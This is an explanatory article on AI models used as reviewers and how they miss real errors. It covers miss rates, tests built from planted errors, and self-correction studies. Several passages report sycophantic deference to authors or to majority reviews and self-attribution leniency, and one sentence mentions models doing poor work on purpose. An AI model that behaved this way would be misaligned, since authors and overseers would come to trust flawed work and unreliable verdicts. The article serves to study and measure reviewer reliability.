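# When AI reviewers miss real errors: sycophancy, self-consistency and measured miss rates

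## What an AI reviewer does and how it can miss an error

AI review means using a language model to look for errors in work such as a computer program, a mathematical proof, a scientific paper or another model's answer. The model that checks the work is the reviewer, though many papers call it a critic, a judge or a verifier. The author is the person or model that produced the work, and is sometimes the same model as the reviewer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, gives the usual reason for using them, which is that people can no longer keep up with the amount of text and code that models produce.

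Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the average of a list of test scores. The function adds up the scores but divides by one less than the number of scores, so for 4, 6 and 8 it returns 9 instead of 6. The programmer passes the code to an AI reviewer, which replies that the function is short, readable and ready to use. A miss is a real error, like this one, that the reviewer does not report.

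### Noticing, locating, reporting and standing by an error

To catch the wrong division, the reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to the divisor, say so in the review, and keep saying so if the programmer objects. If the reviewer fails at any of these steps, the error can remain in the code.

An AI reviewer can notice that something is wrong without locating the error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models that solve math word problems well could find the first wrong step in somebody else's solution. They had trouble even when given a correct solution. A reviewer that detects an error but points to the wrong line sends the author to check a line that is fine, and the author may well then ignore the review.

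A reviewer can also avoid an error without reporting it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write rulings in real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers misstated one procedural fact in one side's arguments, most often what the lower court had decided, and left the correct fact in the case record, where the models could look it up. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the false fact. The others could openly correct it, give the true fact without comment, or leave the matter out. Only an open correction would tell readers that one side had misstated the record.

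The author may also object to a reviewer's finding. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then told them that another model, of stated accuracy, had picked the other one. When Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, could not see its own first answer, its confidence in that answer fell about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. Guessing latitudes differs greatly from reviewing code, but a reviewer that reacted the same way would give up sound findings too easily.

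### Counting misses and false alarms

The opposite of a miss is a false alarm, where the reviewer reports an error that is not one or rejects sound work. Any test of a reviewer has to count both. Take 500 functions, of which 100 contain one error each and 400 contain none, and a reviewer that produces these results:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed function | 60 | 40 | 100 |
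| Sound function | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 80 | 420 | 500 |

The miss rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer doesn't report, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share it does report, 60%, so the two always add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound functions that it flags, 20 out of 400, or 5%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 60 out of 80, or 75%.

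Unlike the miss rate and the false alarm rate, precision depends on how many of the functions are flawed. If only 20 of the 500 were flawed, the same reviewer would catch 12 of them and raise 24 false alarms, so its precision would drop to 12 out of 36, or one third.

The table also assumes that a flag identifies the actual error. A reviewer that rejects the averaging function because of a badly named variable has flagged a faulty function but still missed the error.

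Papers differ in what they call a "false negative" and a "false positive". *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) treats correct code as the "positive" case, so its "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejected (a false alarm), and its "false positive" is a buggy program that the model accepted (a miss). On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the paper reports a false negative rate of 74.1% and a false positive rate of zero for OpenAI's GPT-4o when the prompt asks it to explain its verdict. This means that GPT-4o rejected about three quarters of the correct programs and accepted none of the buggy ones. A reader used to the medical meaning of "false negative", an illness that the test did not detect, would think that GPT-4o had missed about three quarters of the bugs.

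### Threshold and discrimination

That result also shows why a miss rate alone is a poor guide to quality. A reviewer can always miss less by complaining more.

It helps to picture a reviewer that forms some degree of suspicion about each function and reports the ones where the suspicion passes a certain line. The position of that line is its threshold. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells flawed work from sound work, wherever the line sits. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms, with no gain in understanding. With better discrimination, the flawed functions look more suspicious than the sound ones to begin with, so both kinds of mistake can become rarer together. (Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, has a formula for each.)

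Jin and Chen gave five models the same programs with prompts of increasing detail. The simplest asked for a yes or a no, a longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest added a request for a repair. On a set of exercises called MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut its miss rate from 3.7% to zero but raised its false alarm rate from 35.9% to 74.1%. The same request had the opposite effect on Mistral Small 3.1, an open model, on a different set called HumanEval, where its miss rate rose from 6.7% to 14.6% and its false alarm rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1%. In both cases one rate improved and the other worsened, as would happen if the model's threshold for reporting an error had moved. Much of what looks like more careful review under a longer prompt is probably this kind of shift.

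A reviewer's miss rate needs to be read alongside how often it flags correct work, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles every request correctly, then planted a single fault in copies of those runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Models had to judge 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step, missed only 1% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its verdicts did not help distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. The larger Qwen2.5 14B, with the same instructions, missed 14% of the faulty runs but flagged none of the clean ones, which made it the better reviewer despite its higher miss rate.

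### Why a reviewer misses an error

The reviewer may miss an error because it does not understand the subject well enough or, often, because nobody showed it the relevant material. If it sees only the code of the averaging function and not the request for an average, it has no reason to question the divisor. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a model reviewed an answer three separate times and found nothing wrong, because the error could be found only by comparing the answer with a passage the model did not have.

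Mohammadi shows that a test can easily make a reviewer seem to catch errors it isn't detecting. In one condition, the 14B model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, and many of the planted faults left the reply unchanged. The model flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model saw all the steps and was told to check each one, it caught every one of those faults.

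A reviewer can still miss an error when it has access to the material. Mohammadi had also added invented promises to some of the replies, using four different sentences. The step-checking model flagged one of the sentences every time and the other three only once in 42 cases, although all four were plainly visible. Errors of omission seem to be especially hard to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested six models that read both images and text, found that both the models and human readers had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabrication.

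The reviewer may also know enough to catch the error but defer to the author. Suppose the programmer comments that dividing by one less than the count is deliberate, as in statistics. Statisticians do divide that way when they estimate a variance from a sample, so the comment sounds right, and a reviewer might let it override a correct suspicion. Sycophancy is this tendency to side with what a person says or seems to want, against the evidence. Framing is a broader term for anything the reviewer is told about the work beyond its content, such as the author's name, the work's purpose or an earlier verdict.

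Earlier verdicts can strongly influence an AI reviewer's decision. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues had models decide on real submissions to a machine-learning conference after reading four reviews. Three were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was specific and argued for it. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, agreed with the vague majority on 71% of the papers, 47 percentage points more than when it saw the paper alone. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority on 20%, no more than when it saw the paper alone. This is only indirect evidence on sycophancy because the pressure came from other reviewers rather than the author, but it suggests that how easily a reviewer gives way depends heavily on the model.

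A reviewer may also show self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate the same work higher when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues found a closely related effect in their latitude experiments. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when that answer was visible. It was not simply copying the visible answer, because when the researchers gave it a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and presented a wrong answer as its own, it reread the question and switched in 74.5% of trials. The effect depended on Gemma taking the first answer to be its own. When the researchers attributed that answer to a different model, Gemma switched in 33.2% of trials with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

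Finally, the reviewer may share the author's mistake. If the model that wrote the averaging function has wrongly learned to divide by one less than the count, it will make the same mistake during the review, even in a new conversation where nothing marks the code as its own. A reviewer that didn't know how to compute an average might at least be unsure, but this one works out the same wrong answer as the author and treats the match as confirmation. A shared miss is an error that two reviewers both fail to report.

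The reviewer's approval reads much the same whichever of these causes led to the miss, so researchers can seldom tell the cause from a single miss. They have to change one thing at a time and see whether the reviewer then catches the error. They can supply the missing document, delete the author's comment, start a new session or use another model. A model may also do poor work on purpose, which is a different cause and needs different remedies.

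### The meanings of "self-consistency"

The word "self-consistency" turns up in discussions of several of these causes, and it does not always mean the same thing.

Kumaran and colleagues use "self-consistency" as psychologists do, to mean the drive to keep agreeing with what one has already said. This drive operates within a conversation, where the model can see its earlier output.

Self-consistency can also mean that a model gives the same answer each time someone asks it the same question, without seeing its previous answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study cases where the repeated answer is wrong, which they call self-consistent errors. They take the model's default answer to a question and then draw 15 more with some randomness. If all 16 mean the same thing and are wrong, the error counts as self-consistent. In the model families they tested, larger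 models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but roughly as many self-consistent errors as small models.

Self-consistency is also the name of a method. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample many lines of reasoning for each question and take the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The method assumes that wrong reasoning leads to many different answers while correct reasoning leads to one. It fails on self-consistent errors because the samples all give the same wrong answer. Detectors that look for disagreement between samples fail for the same reason, and the one that Tan and colleagues tested performed at or below chance on such errors.

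(To add to the confusion, Jin and Chen use the word for whether a reviewer's verdict agrees with its own explanation.)

Running the review in a fresh session removes the earlier answer that the model would tend to stay consistent with, but it doesn't help when the model would give the same answer without seeing the earlier one.

### Early research on self-correction

Much of the early evidence on AI review comes from research on self-correction, where a model reviews and revises its own answer. Several papers had reported large gains from this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of the best-known gains came from flawed experiments, which used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without that help, accuracy fell. GPT-4's score on a sample of GSM8K problems dropped from 95.5% to 91.5%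 after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on this test, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix an incorrect one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing errors separately. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words, with the first wrong step in each labelled, if there was one. The best model, GPT-4, identified that step, or correctly said there was none, in only 52.87% of cases. The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it redo the reasoning from that point. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made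 at most about 11% of the right ones wrong. Giving it a random location instead repaired far fewer wrong answers. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, similarly concluded that the bottleneck was producing reliable feedback. They found that self-correction worked when the feedback came from outside, for example from running the code, or when the model had large-scale training for it, and also on a few tasks where checking is unusually easy.

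Failing to find errors may not fully explain why models fail to correct them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) split the process into detection, localization and correction, and tested three older models on their own wrong answers to math problems. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its wrong answers as wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet they corrected similar shares, 27% and 29%, when Li asked them to check and correct their work. A model can evidently correct an answer by solving the problem again, without first judging the answer wrong. Li measured detection only on wrong answers, so there is no false alarm rate, and GPT-3.5 may simply have been quicker to call any answer wrong. Hints about the error's location, which the models generated themselves, lowered the correction rate for these two models but raised it for the third, DeepSeek, from 5 to 8 of its 30 errors.

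The models in the 2023 experiments are also several generations old, and later results are mixed. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them unprompted. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), however, describes a blind spot in self-correction. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared several methods across several models. Self-Refine, which uses no outside help, raised average accuracy on a set of very hard science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. Reflexion without its external tools made results worse on five of six question sets, and models already trained to reason at length gained little from any of the methods.

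## Building a test set with known errors and counting the misses

Most of the self-correction experiments used problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a model had overlooked a mistake. A scientific paper has no answer key, so if a reviewer reports four errors, nobody knows how many it missed. To measure misses, researchers plant errors in a paper, record what they changed and where, and count how many of the changes the reviewer reports.

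In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) and gave the altered papers to twelve AI reviewers. The same steps would work for code or legal documents.

### Choosing the papers

The test papers need to be newer than the models' training data. A model that saw the original paper in training could spot an altered number from memory, so the test wouldn't show how well it finds errors in new work. Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from 15 July 2026, both after the knowledge cutoff (the point where training data ends) of every model they used. A date after the cutoff still doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen a paper. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS* that companies don't promise to keep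 newer material out of later rounds of training.

It also helps if the papers have few errors of their own, because a model that reports a serious genuine flaw instead of the planted one is still scored as having missed the error. Xi and colleagues therefore used papers that had passed peer review at a large machine-learning conference.

A test set becomes less useful once it is public, because later models may train on it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, still put a whole test online, reasoning that anyone can repeat it with ten new papers.

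### Planting the errors and keeping a clean copy

The reviewer must be able to detect the error from the material it is given. The usual method is to change a statement in one place and leave the evidence against it elsewhere. In an example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the altered paper claims a 2.5-fold speed-up, but its results still report 2.25.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in citations (where the paper misreports what another paper found), in numbers and in mathematics, plus a mixed group called general issues, such as a method that doesn't match the results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Among the numerical errors, a subtle one changed a count of galaxies from 47,279 to 47,269. A clear one changed a computing time from 4 minutes to 6, contradicting the 200-fold speedup from 13 hours given in the same sentence.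 A blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in the abstract, while the body of the paper still listed 14.

The researchers spread each paper's twelve errors over three copies, with one error of each type in each copy, so that no copy had an unrealistic number of mistakes. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for its three mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors instead of 360. The researchers also checked whether a blatant error drew attention away from the others in its copy, and found no sign of it.

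Severity was a poor guide to how hard an error was to find. Detection rates mostly rose with severity, but among the general issues in the machine-learning papers, the reviewers found on average 71% of the subtle errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle group included slips such as "affect" for "effect", which hardly matter but are easy to see. A tester would do better to grade importance and difficulty separately.

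Writing hundreds of errors by hand is slow, so researchers often have a model do it. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used five steps:

1. A program picks out passages that could carry an error, such as equations, proofs and descriptions of experiments.
2. A model rewrites some of them and explains what is now wrong.
3. A program discards edits that change nothing, overlap or break the file.
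4. A second model discards edits that look like mere typos or leave the text correct.
5. The surviving edits go into the paper.

The researchers then checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. A test like this counts a miss even when a reviewer rightly ignores a harmless edit, so faulty test items probably account for some of its miss rate.

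Each paper also needs a copy without planted errors, to show how often the reviewer raises false alarms. This copy can also show whether the reviewer would have made the same complaint without the planted error, as happened in Mohammadi's customer-support test.

A "clean" original has no planted errors but may have errors of its own, so someone has to judge every flag the reviewer raises on it. Zubeldia and colleagues used programs to check flags about numbers and mathematics, and panels of models for the rest. The models' judgments of general issues correlated only moderately with each other, between 0.32 and 0.58, while their judgments of whether a review mentioned a planted error correlated at 0.90 or higher. The false alarm figures are therefore less certain than the miss rates.

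### Running the reviewer and matching its findings

The tester then runs the reviewer on every copy and should record the exact model, the date, the prompt and the settings. Litvak notes that several model names are aliases, so the provider can update the model without changing the name. The two commercial review tools Litvak tested show no version number, so the date is the only clue to which version was used.

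The next step is to decide which planted errors the reviewer found. Xi and colleagues counted an error as found if the passage the reviewer quoted overlapped enough with the altered text, or if a model judged that the two corresponded. With this method, a reviewer can get credit for flagging the right sentence for the wrong reason. Nguyen and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the reviewer had to quote the right passage and a model had to judge that the reviewer's explanation described the planted error.

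Zubeldia and colleagues had three models from different companies vote on each error. If the vote was split or the judgments were uncertain, one model rechecked the error using the full paper. The researchers also tested whether judges favoured reviewers from their own company and found no sign of it.

A person should check at least part of the matching by hand. One of the researchers did this for a single paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The detection rate for that paper was 34.8% by the panel's judgments and 31.1% by the researcher's. One paper is weak evidence, but a larger check by Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern. On 253 decisions where two human annotators agreed, the automatic matching gave the same answer in 246, and six of the seven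 exceptions favoured the reviewer. Automatic matching probably makes miss rates look slightly lower than they are.

### The effect of the model, the prompt and the tools

Zubeldia and colleagues tested three general models with a single call each: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested Claude Code, an agent running on Opus 4.7 that could execute programs and download papers. Each received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a "structured" prompt with almost 6,000 words of detailed checking instructions. In a follow-up, the researchers tried a 471-word prompt that only listed the kinds of error to look for, with a short example of each.

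The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each reviewer found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. The rest are misses.

| Reviewer | One sentence | 471 words | Almost 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 / 63.9 | 68.9 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 | 52.5 / 65.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 / 11.1 | 20.9 / 48.9 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
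| Claude Code | 28.8 / 34.4 | 53.1 / 66.7 | 61.0 / 73.3 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on the miss rate. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 missed 39.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 88.1%.

A better prompt helped the weaker models more, and in most cases the 471-word version gave the larger part of the gain. In astrophysics, however, 17% to 27% of the single models' flags on the clean copies were false with that version, compared with 1% to 9% for the one-sentence prompt and 3% to 6% for the longest one. (These are shares of flags, not false alarm rates.) Some of the 471-word prompt's gain may come from a lower threshold for flagging. The longest prompt seems to have made Gemini better at telling errors from correct text in astrophysics, because Gemini found three times as many errors while the false share of its flags fell from 7.0% to 5.6%. On the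 machine-learning papers, the longest prompt raised the false share for all three models.

Tools helped only when the prompt led the model to use them. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read the paper and replied without running any code, and it found fewer errors than a single call to the same model. With the longest prompt, it wrote and ran 21 programs on the astrophysics papers and beat the single call by 12 percentage points on numerical errors and 16 on mathematical errors, the two types that a program can check. The tools made no clear difference on the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer equations.

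Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers that the preprints cited, but it never did. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, always downloads them, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, Skepthical lost this advantage. It found 53.3% of the citation errors, and a single call to GPT-5.5 with the longest prompt found 57.8%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the machine-learning literature well enough to judge many citations from memory. Skepthical's citation checker missed errors mainly because it had not picked the affected claims for checking.

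Skepthical also combines models from three companies and checks equations and numbers with programs. It found 76.7% of all the errors in machine learning and 70.6% in astrophysics. The astrophysics rate was the highest in that field, but GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt came within two points of it at much lower cost. Of the three outside systems, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% in astrophysics, the only field where the researchers ran it. The other two, small open models trained to review papers, never found more than 2.8%.

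### Errors of omission

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several general models and two paid review tools on the papers in March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught the most errors, 71, and a paid tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

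In one case, Litvak removed the paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a research plan before collecting the data) and the statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers measured many things and reported only what worked. None of the reviewers asked about this.

A changed number usually contradicts something else in the paper, but a deletion can leave a text that still reads well. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to know what such a paper should contain and check that it's there. Litvak compares this to AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models were bad at identifying the deleted parts of a document even when they were also given the original.

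Alternatively, the reviewers may have treated the absence of such a statement as normal, because many real psychology papers don't include one. Giving them a journal's reporting checklist would help tell the two explanations apart.

A test set that only alters or adds text will probably understate the miss rate. The planted errors that Zubeldia and colleagues give as examples delete at most a phrase or a term in an equation.

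### Why the results differ so much

Two other tests gave much lower detection rates. Xi and colleagues planted 713 errors, and the best model, GPT-5, found 39.1% of them when it could name up to ten suspicious passages and 9.0% when only its first choice counted. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 papers with one planted logical error each, and its reviewers found between 2% and 27% of the errors.

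| Test | Material | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics and machine learning | 1% to 81% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 30% to 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields, from econometrics to genomics | 12% to 72% |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 20% to 39% |
| Fang and colleagues | Papers with one logical error each | 2% to 27% |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of reviewers. GPT-5.5 had fairly similar results in the first three tests, catching 61% to 81%, 66% to 71%, and 60% to 72% of the errors, depending on the prompt and setup. Reviewer3 caught 30% in one test and 26.5% in another. Fang and colleagues mostly tested small models with 8 billion parameters, and the one large model they used, a version of Qwen3.5, found 15% to 21%. Xi and colleagues tested models from 2025.

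The miss rate also depends on how hard the errors are, and a tester can get almost any rate by choosing which errors to keep. Xi and colleagues had a model plant errors that undermined a paper's main claims. The same model, in a new session, then looked for each error, and the researchers threw out the ones it found. Together with their other filters, this cut the errors GPT-5 had planted from 9,154 to 632, so the remaining errors were bound to be hard. The models caught nearly everything in Litvak's first batch, so Litvak replaced it with harder errors.

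(GPT-5 later found 30.9% of the surviving errors that it had planted itself. It had failed to find the same errors during the filtering, so a second attempt can evidently catch a good deal that the first one missed. Some of this may come from the looser matching in the main test, and from the fact that GPT-5 read finished PDFs there instead of the source files.)

Reviewers also differ in how much they write. Nguyen and colleagues tested OpenAIReview, which goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. It raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 59.8% with a single plain prompt to 71.6%. Almost all of the gain was on errors in reasoning, claims and experiments, while detection of small edits to equations stayed close to 46%. The researchers think OpenAIReview helps mainly by letting the model make more comments. Reviewer3, by contrast,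 reports only a handful of high-priority points, which fits Litvak's count of 125 comments across the ten papers, compared with 512 from GPT-5.5. Neither test measured false alarms on clean copies, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a lower threshold for commenting.

The tests differ in what they count as a detection. Fang and colleagues gave credit only if the final review listed the error as a weakness. Their own reviewer keeps a log as it reads, so they could examine 150 of its misses to see why they happened. When the planted error was in the paper's conclusions, the reviewer had logged the inconsistency in 44% of the misses but left it out of the review in favour of other points. When the error was in the results, about half of the misses happened because the reviewer didn't compare the altered number with the table or figure. The hardest errors to catch reversed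 cause and effect, since "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible.

None of these figures cover the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4), which may well miss fewer errors. But a newer model isn't always a better reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 of Litvak's errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, though a gap that small could be chance.

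### How many planted errors are enough

Litvak's best result, 71 of 100 errors caught, is an estimate, and another 100 errors of the same kind would give a slightly different number. If a reviewer catches a share p of n errors, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.71 × 0.29/100), or about 0.045. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 62% to 80%. The corresponding interval for the miss rate is about 20% to 38%. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many errors.

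The formula fails when the reviewer misses nothing, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 10% would still have a 0.9³⁰ chance, or about 4%, of catching all 30 errors in a test. A perfect score on that test therefore rules out miss rates much above 10%, but not 8% or 9%. As a rule of thumb, a reviewer that catches all n errors could still have a miss rate of up to about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 errors with no misses.

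Results for a single type of error are much less certain than the totals because Zubeldia and colleagues had only about 45 errors of each type in each field. In astrophysics, for example, Claude Code with the one-sentence prompt found 42% of the errors in numbers, plus or minus 18 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If some papers are much harder to review than others, 100 errors in ten papers provide less information than 100 errors in 100 papers. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole papers instead of single errors. This adjustment made little difference in their data because finding one error in a paper did little to predict finding another.

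Testing more reviewers on the same errors doesn't solve the problem either. If ten reviewers each check the same 100 errors, they give 1,000 verdicts, but the test still covers only 100 errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* therefore groups the verdicts by error in its statistical analysis, which gives 145 groups.

When two reviewers are tested on the same errors, the comparison depends on the errors that only one of them caught. Suppose that out of 100 errors, one reviewer catches 71 and the other 66, with 15 caught only by the first and 10 only by the second. If the two were equally good, each of those 25 errors would be equally likely to be caught by either one, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would happen about 42% of the time. This five-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the first reviewer is better.

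### Planted errors and natural errors

Users want to know how often a reviewer misses the mistakes that authors really make. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. Their checker used GPT-5 twice, first to find objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and calculations, and then to remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

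They couldn't measure the miss rate on these papers, because they would have had to find every mistake themselves. Instead they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had helped write, and the checker found 60% of the planted errors.

One could use this to estimate the true number of mistakes per paper. Multiplying 4.66 by the precision and dividing by 60% gives about 6.5. This is rough, partly because all 60 papers had at least one flag that the checker considered serious. But if the checker finds only 30% of natural mistakes, the same flags would imply about 13 mistakes per paper.

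Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Errors in a published paper have already got past its authors and human reviewers, which most planted errors have not. A planted error also tends to contradict the rest of the paper, whereas an author who misunderstands something may repeat the same mistake throughout. Nguyen and colleagues add that models may plant the kinds of error that other models easily notice.

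Bianchi and colleagues' checker found some deep mistakes in papers that had passed peer review. In one paper, it objected to a step in a proof, and a human reviewer then constructed a counterexample to the theorem. In another, it found a mistake in probability theory that invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. These examples show that AI reviewers can find more than surface contradictions, but we can't calculate a miss rate from them.

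The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of error types. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the longest prompt found 18% of the citation errors but between 73% and 80% of each other type. It found 61% overall because the researchers planted the types in roughly equal numbers. If half of the errors in real papers were citation errors, it would find about 47% of all errors.

Nobody knows the real mix of error types. Of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged, 54% were in mathematics and formulas, but that count leaves out any type of mistake the checker can't detect. Litvak considered correcting for this by scaling up each type according to how rarely reviewers catch it. If they catch 10% of a type, the true number is presumably ten times what they report. This correction fails for errors that no reviewer catches, like the seven omissions.

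Another option is to use real errors that people have already found, for example in withdrawn papers. Xi and colleagues decided against this, partly because it's often unclear from withdrawal notes exactly what was wrong. Labelling the errors by hand solves that problem but takes a lot of work, and one such collection they describe has only 91 errors from 83 papers. It also contains only errors that somebody found.

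## Choosing between the same session and a fresh one for self-review

People often ask a model to check work it has just written, either in the same conversation or by pasting the work into a new one. The usual argument for a new conversation is that a model judges work more leniently when the conversation shows that it wrote it. Some experiments strongly support this, while others find almost no difference.

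### How a model reads a conversation

A chat program joins all the messages of a conversation into one text before passing it to the model. A marker before each turn labels it as the user's, the model's own (the "assistant" turn) or something else, such as the output of a tool. The model reads the whole text and writes the next turn.

If the programmer asks "Is this right?" straight after the model writes the averaging function with the wrong divisor, the code is in an assistant turn, after the request and the rest of the discussion. If the programmer pastes the code into a new conversation instead, the same code is in a user turn with nothing before it.

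Training mostly rewards chat models for responding to what a user or a tool has supplied, and much less for rechecking their own earlier text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is why models often leave an error alone in their own reasoning but object to it when it is labelled as someone else's.

### The same error in the user's turn and the model's turn

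In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui tested whether a model treats an error differently when it appears in the model's own turn rather than the user's. One question asks what 1 + 1 is. Tsui placed the wrong answer, "The answer is 3", either in the model's turn for the model to continue, or after the question in the user's turn for the model to answer. In the paper's example, the model corrected the error when it was in the user's turn, but ended its turn without correcting it when it was in its own.

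The test has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 grade-school math problems with an error that GPT-4.1 had planted in the solution, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes from model-written solutions. Tsui counted how often a model still reached the correct final answer. A model that manages this when the error is in the user's turn evidently knows enough to get past it, so ignorance can't explain why it fails when the error is in its own turn. Tsui measures the gap as follows:

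blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On the grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. The average blind spot over 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

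The blind spot measures the relative gap between a model's accuracies in the two versions, not its miss rate. A model with accuracies of 2% and 4% would have a blind spot of 50%, even though it fails at least 96% of the time in both versions.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn, and the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

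| Problems | Error in the model's turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Grade-school math | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder math | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The models could evidently correct an error in their own turn, but they rarely started to. Tsui thinks the reason is their training data. In five common sets of training conversations, the median example contains no words like "Wait", "However" or "Hold on", so these sets seldom show anyone stopping to correct a mistake. In two sets that reasoning models generated, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

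To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Most of this gain is real, because the model's accuracy with the error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The rest comes from the trained model doing worse when the error was in the user's turn (55.6% instead of 65.2% on the grade-school problems), which also reduces the measured blind spot.

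Models that reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-32B reached the correct answer in 4.5% of cases on average with reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. Most leading models now reason this way, so the 64.5% average probably overstates the problem for them.

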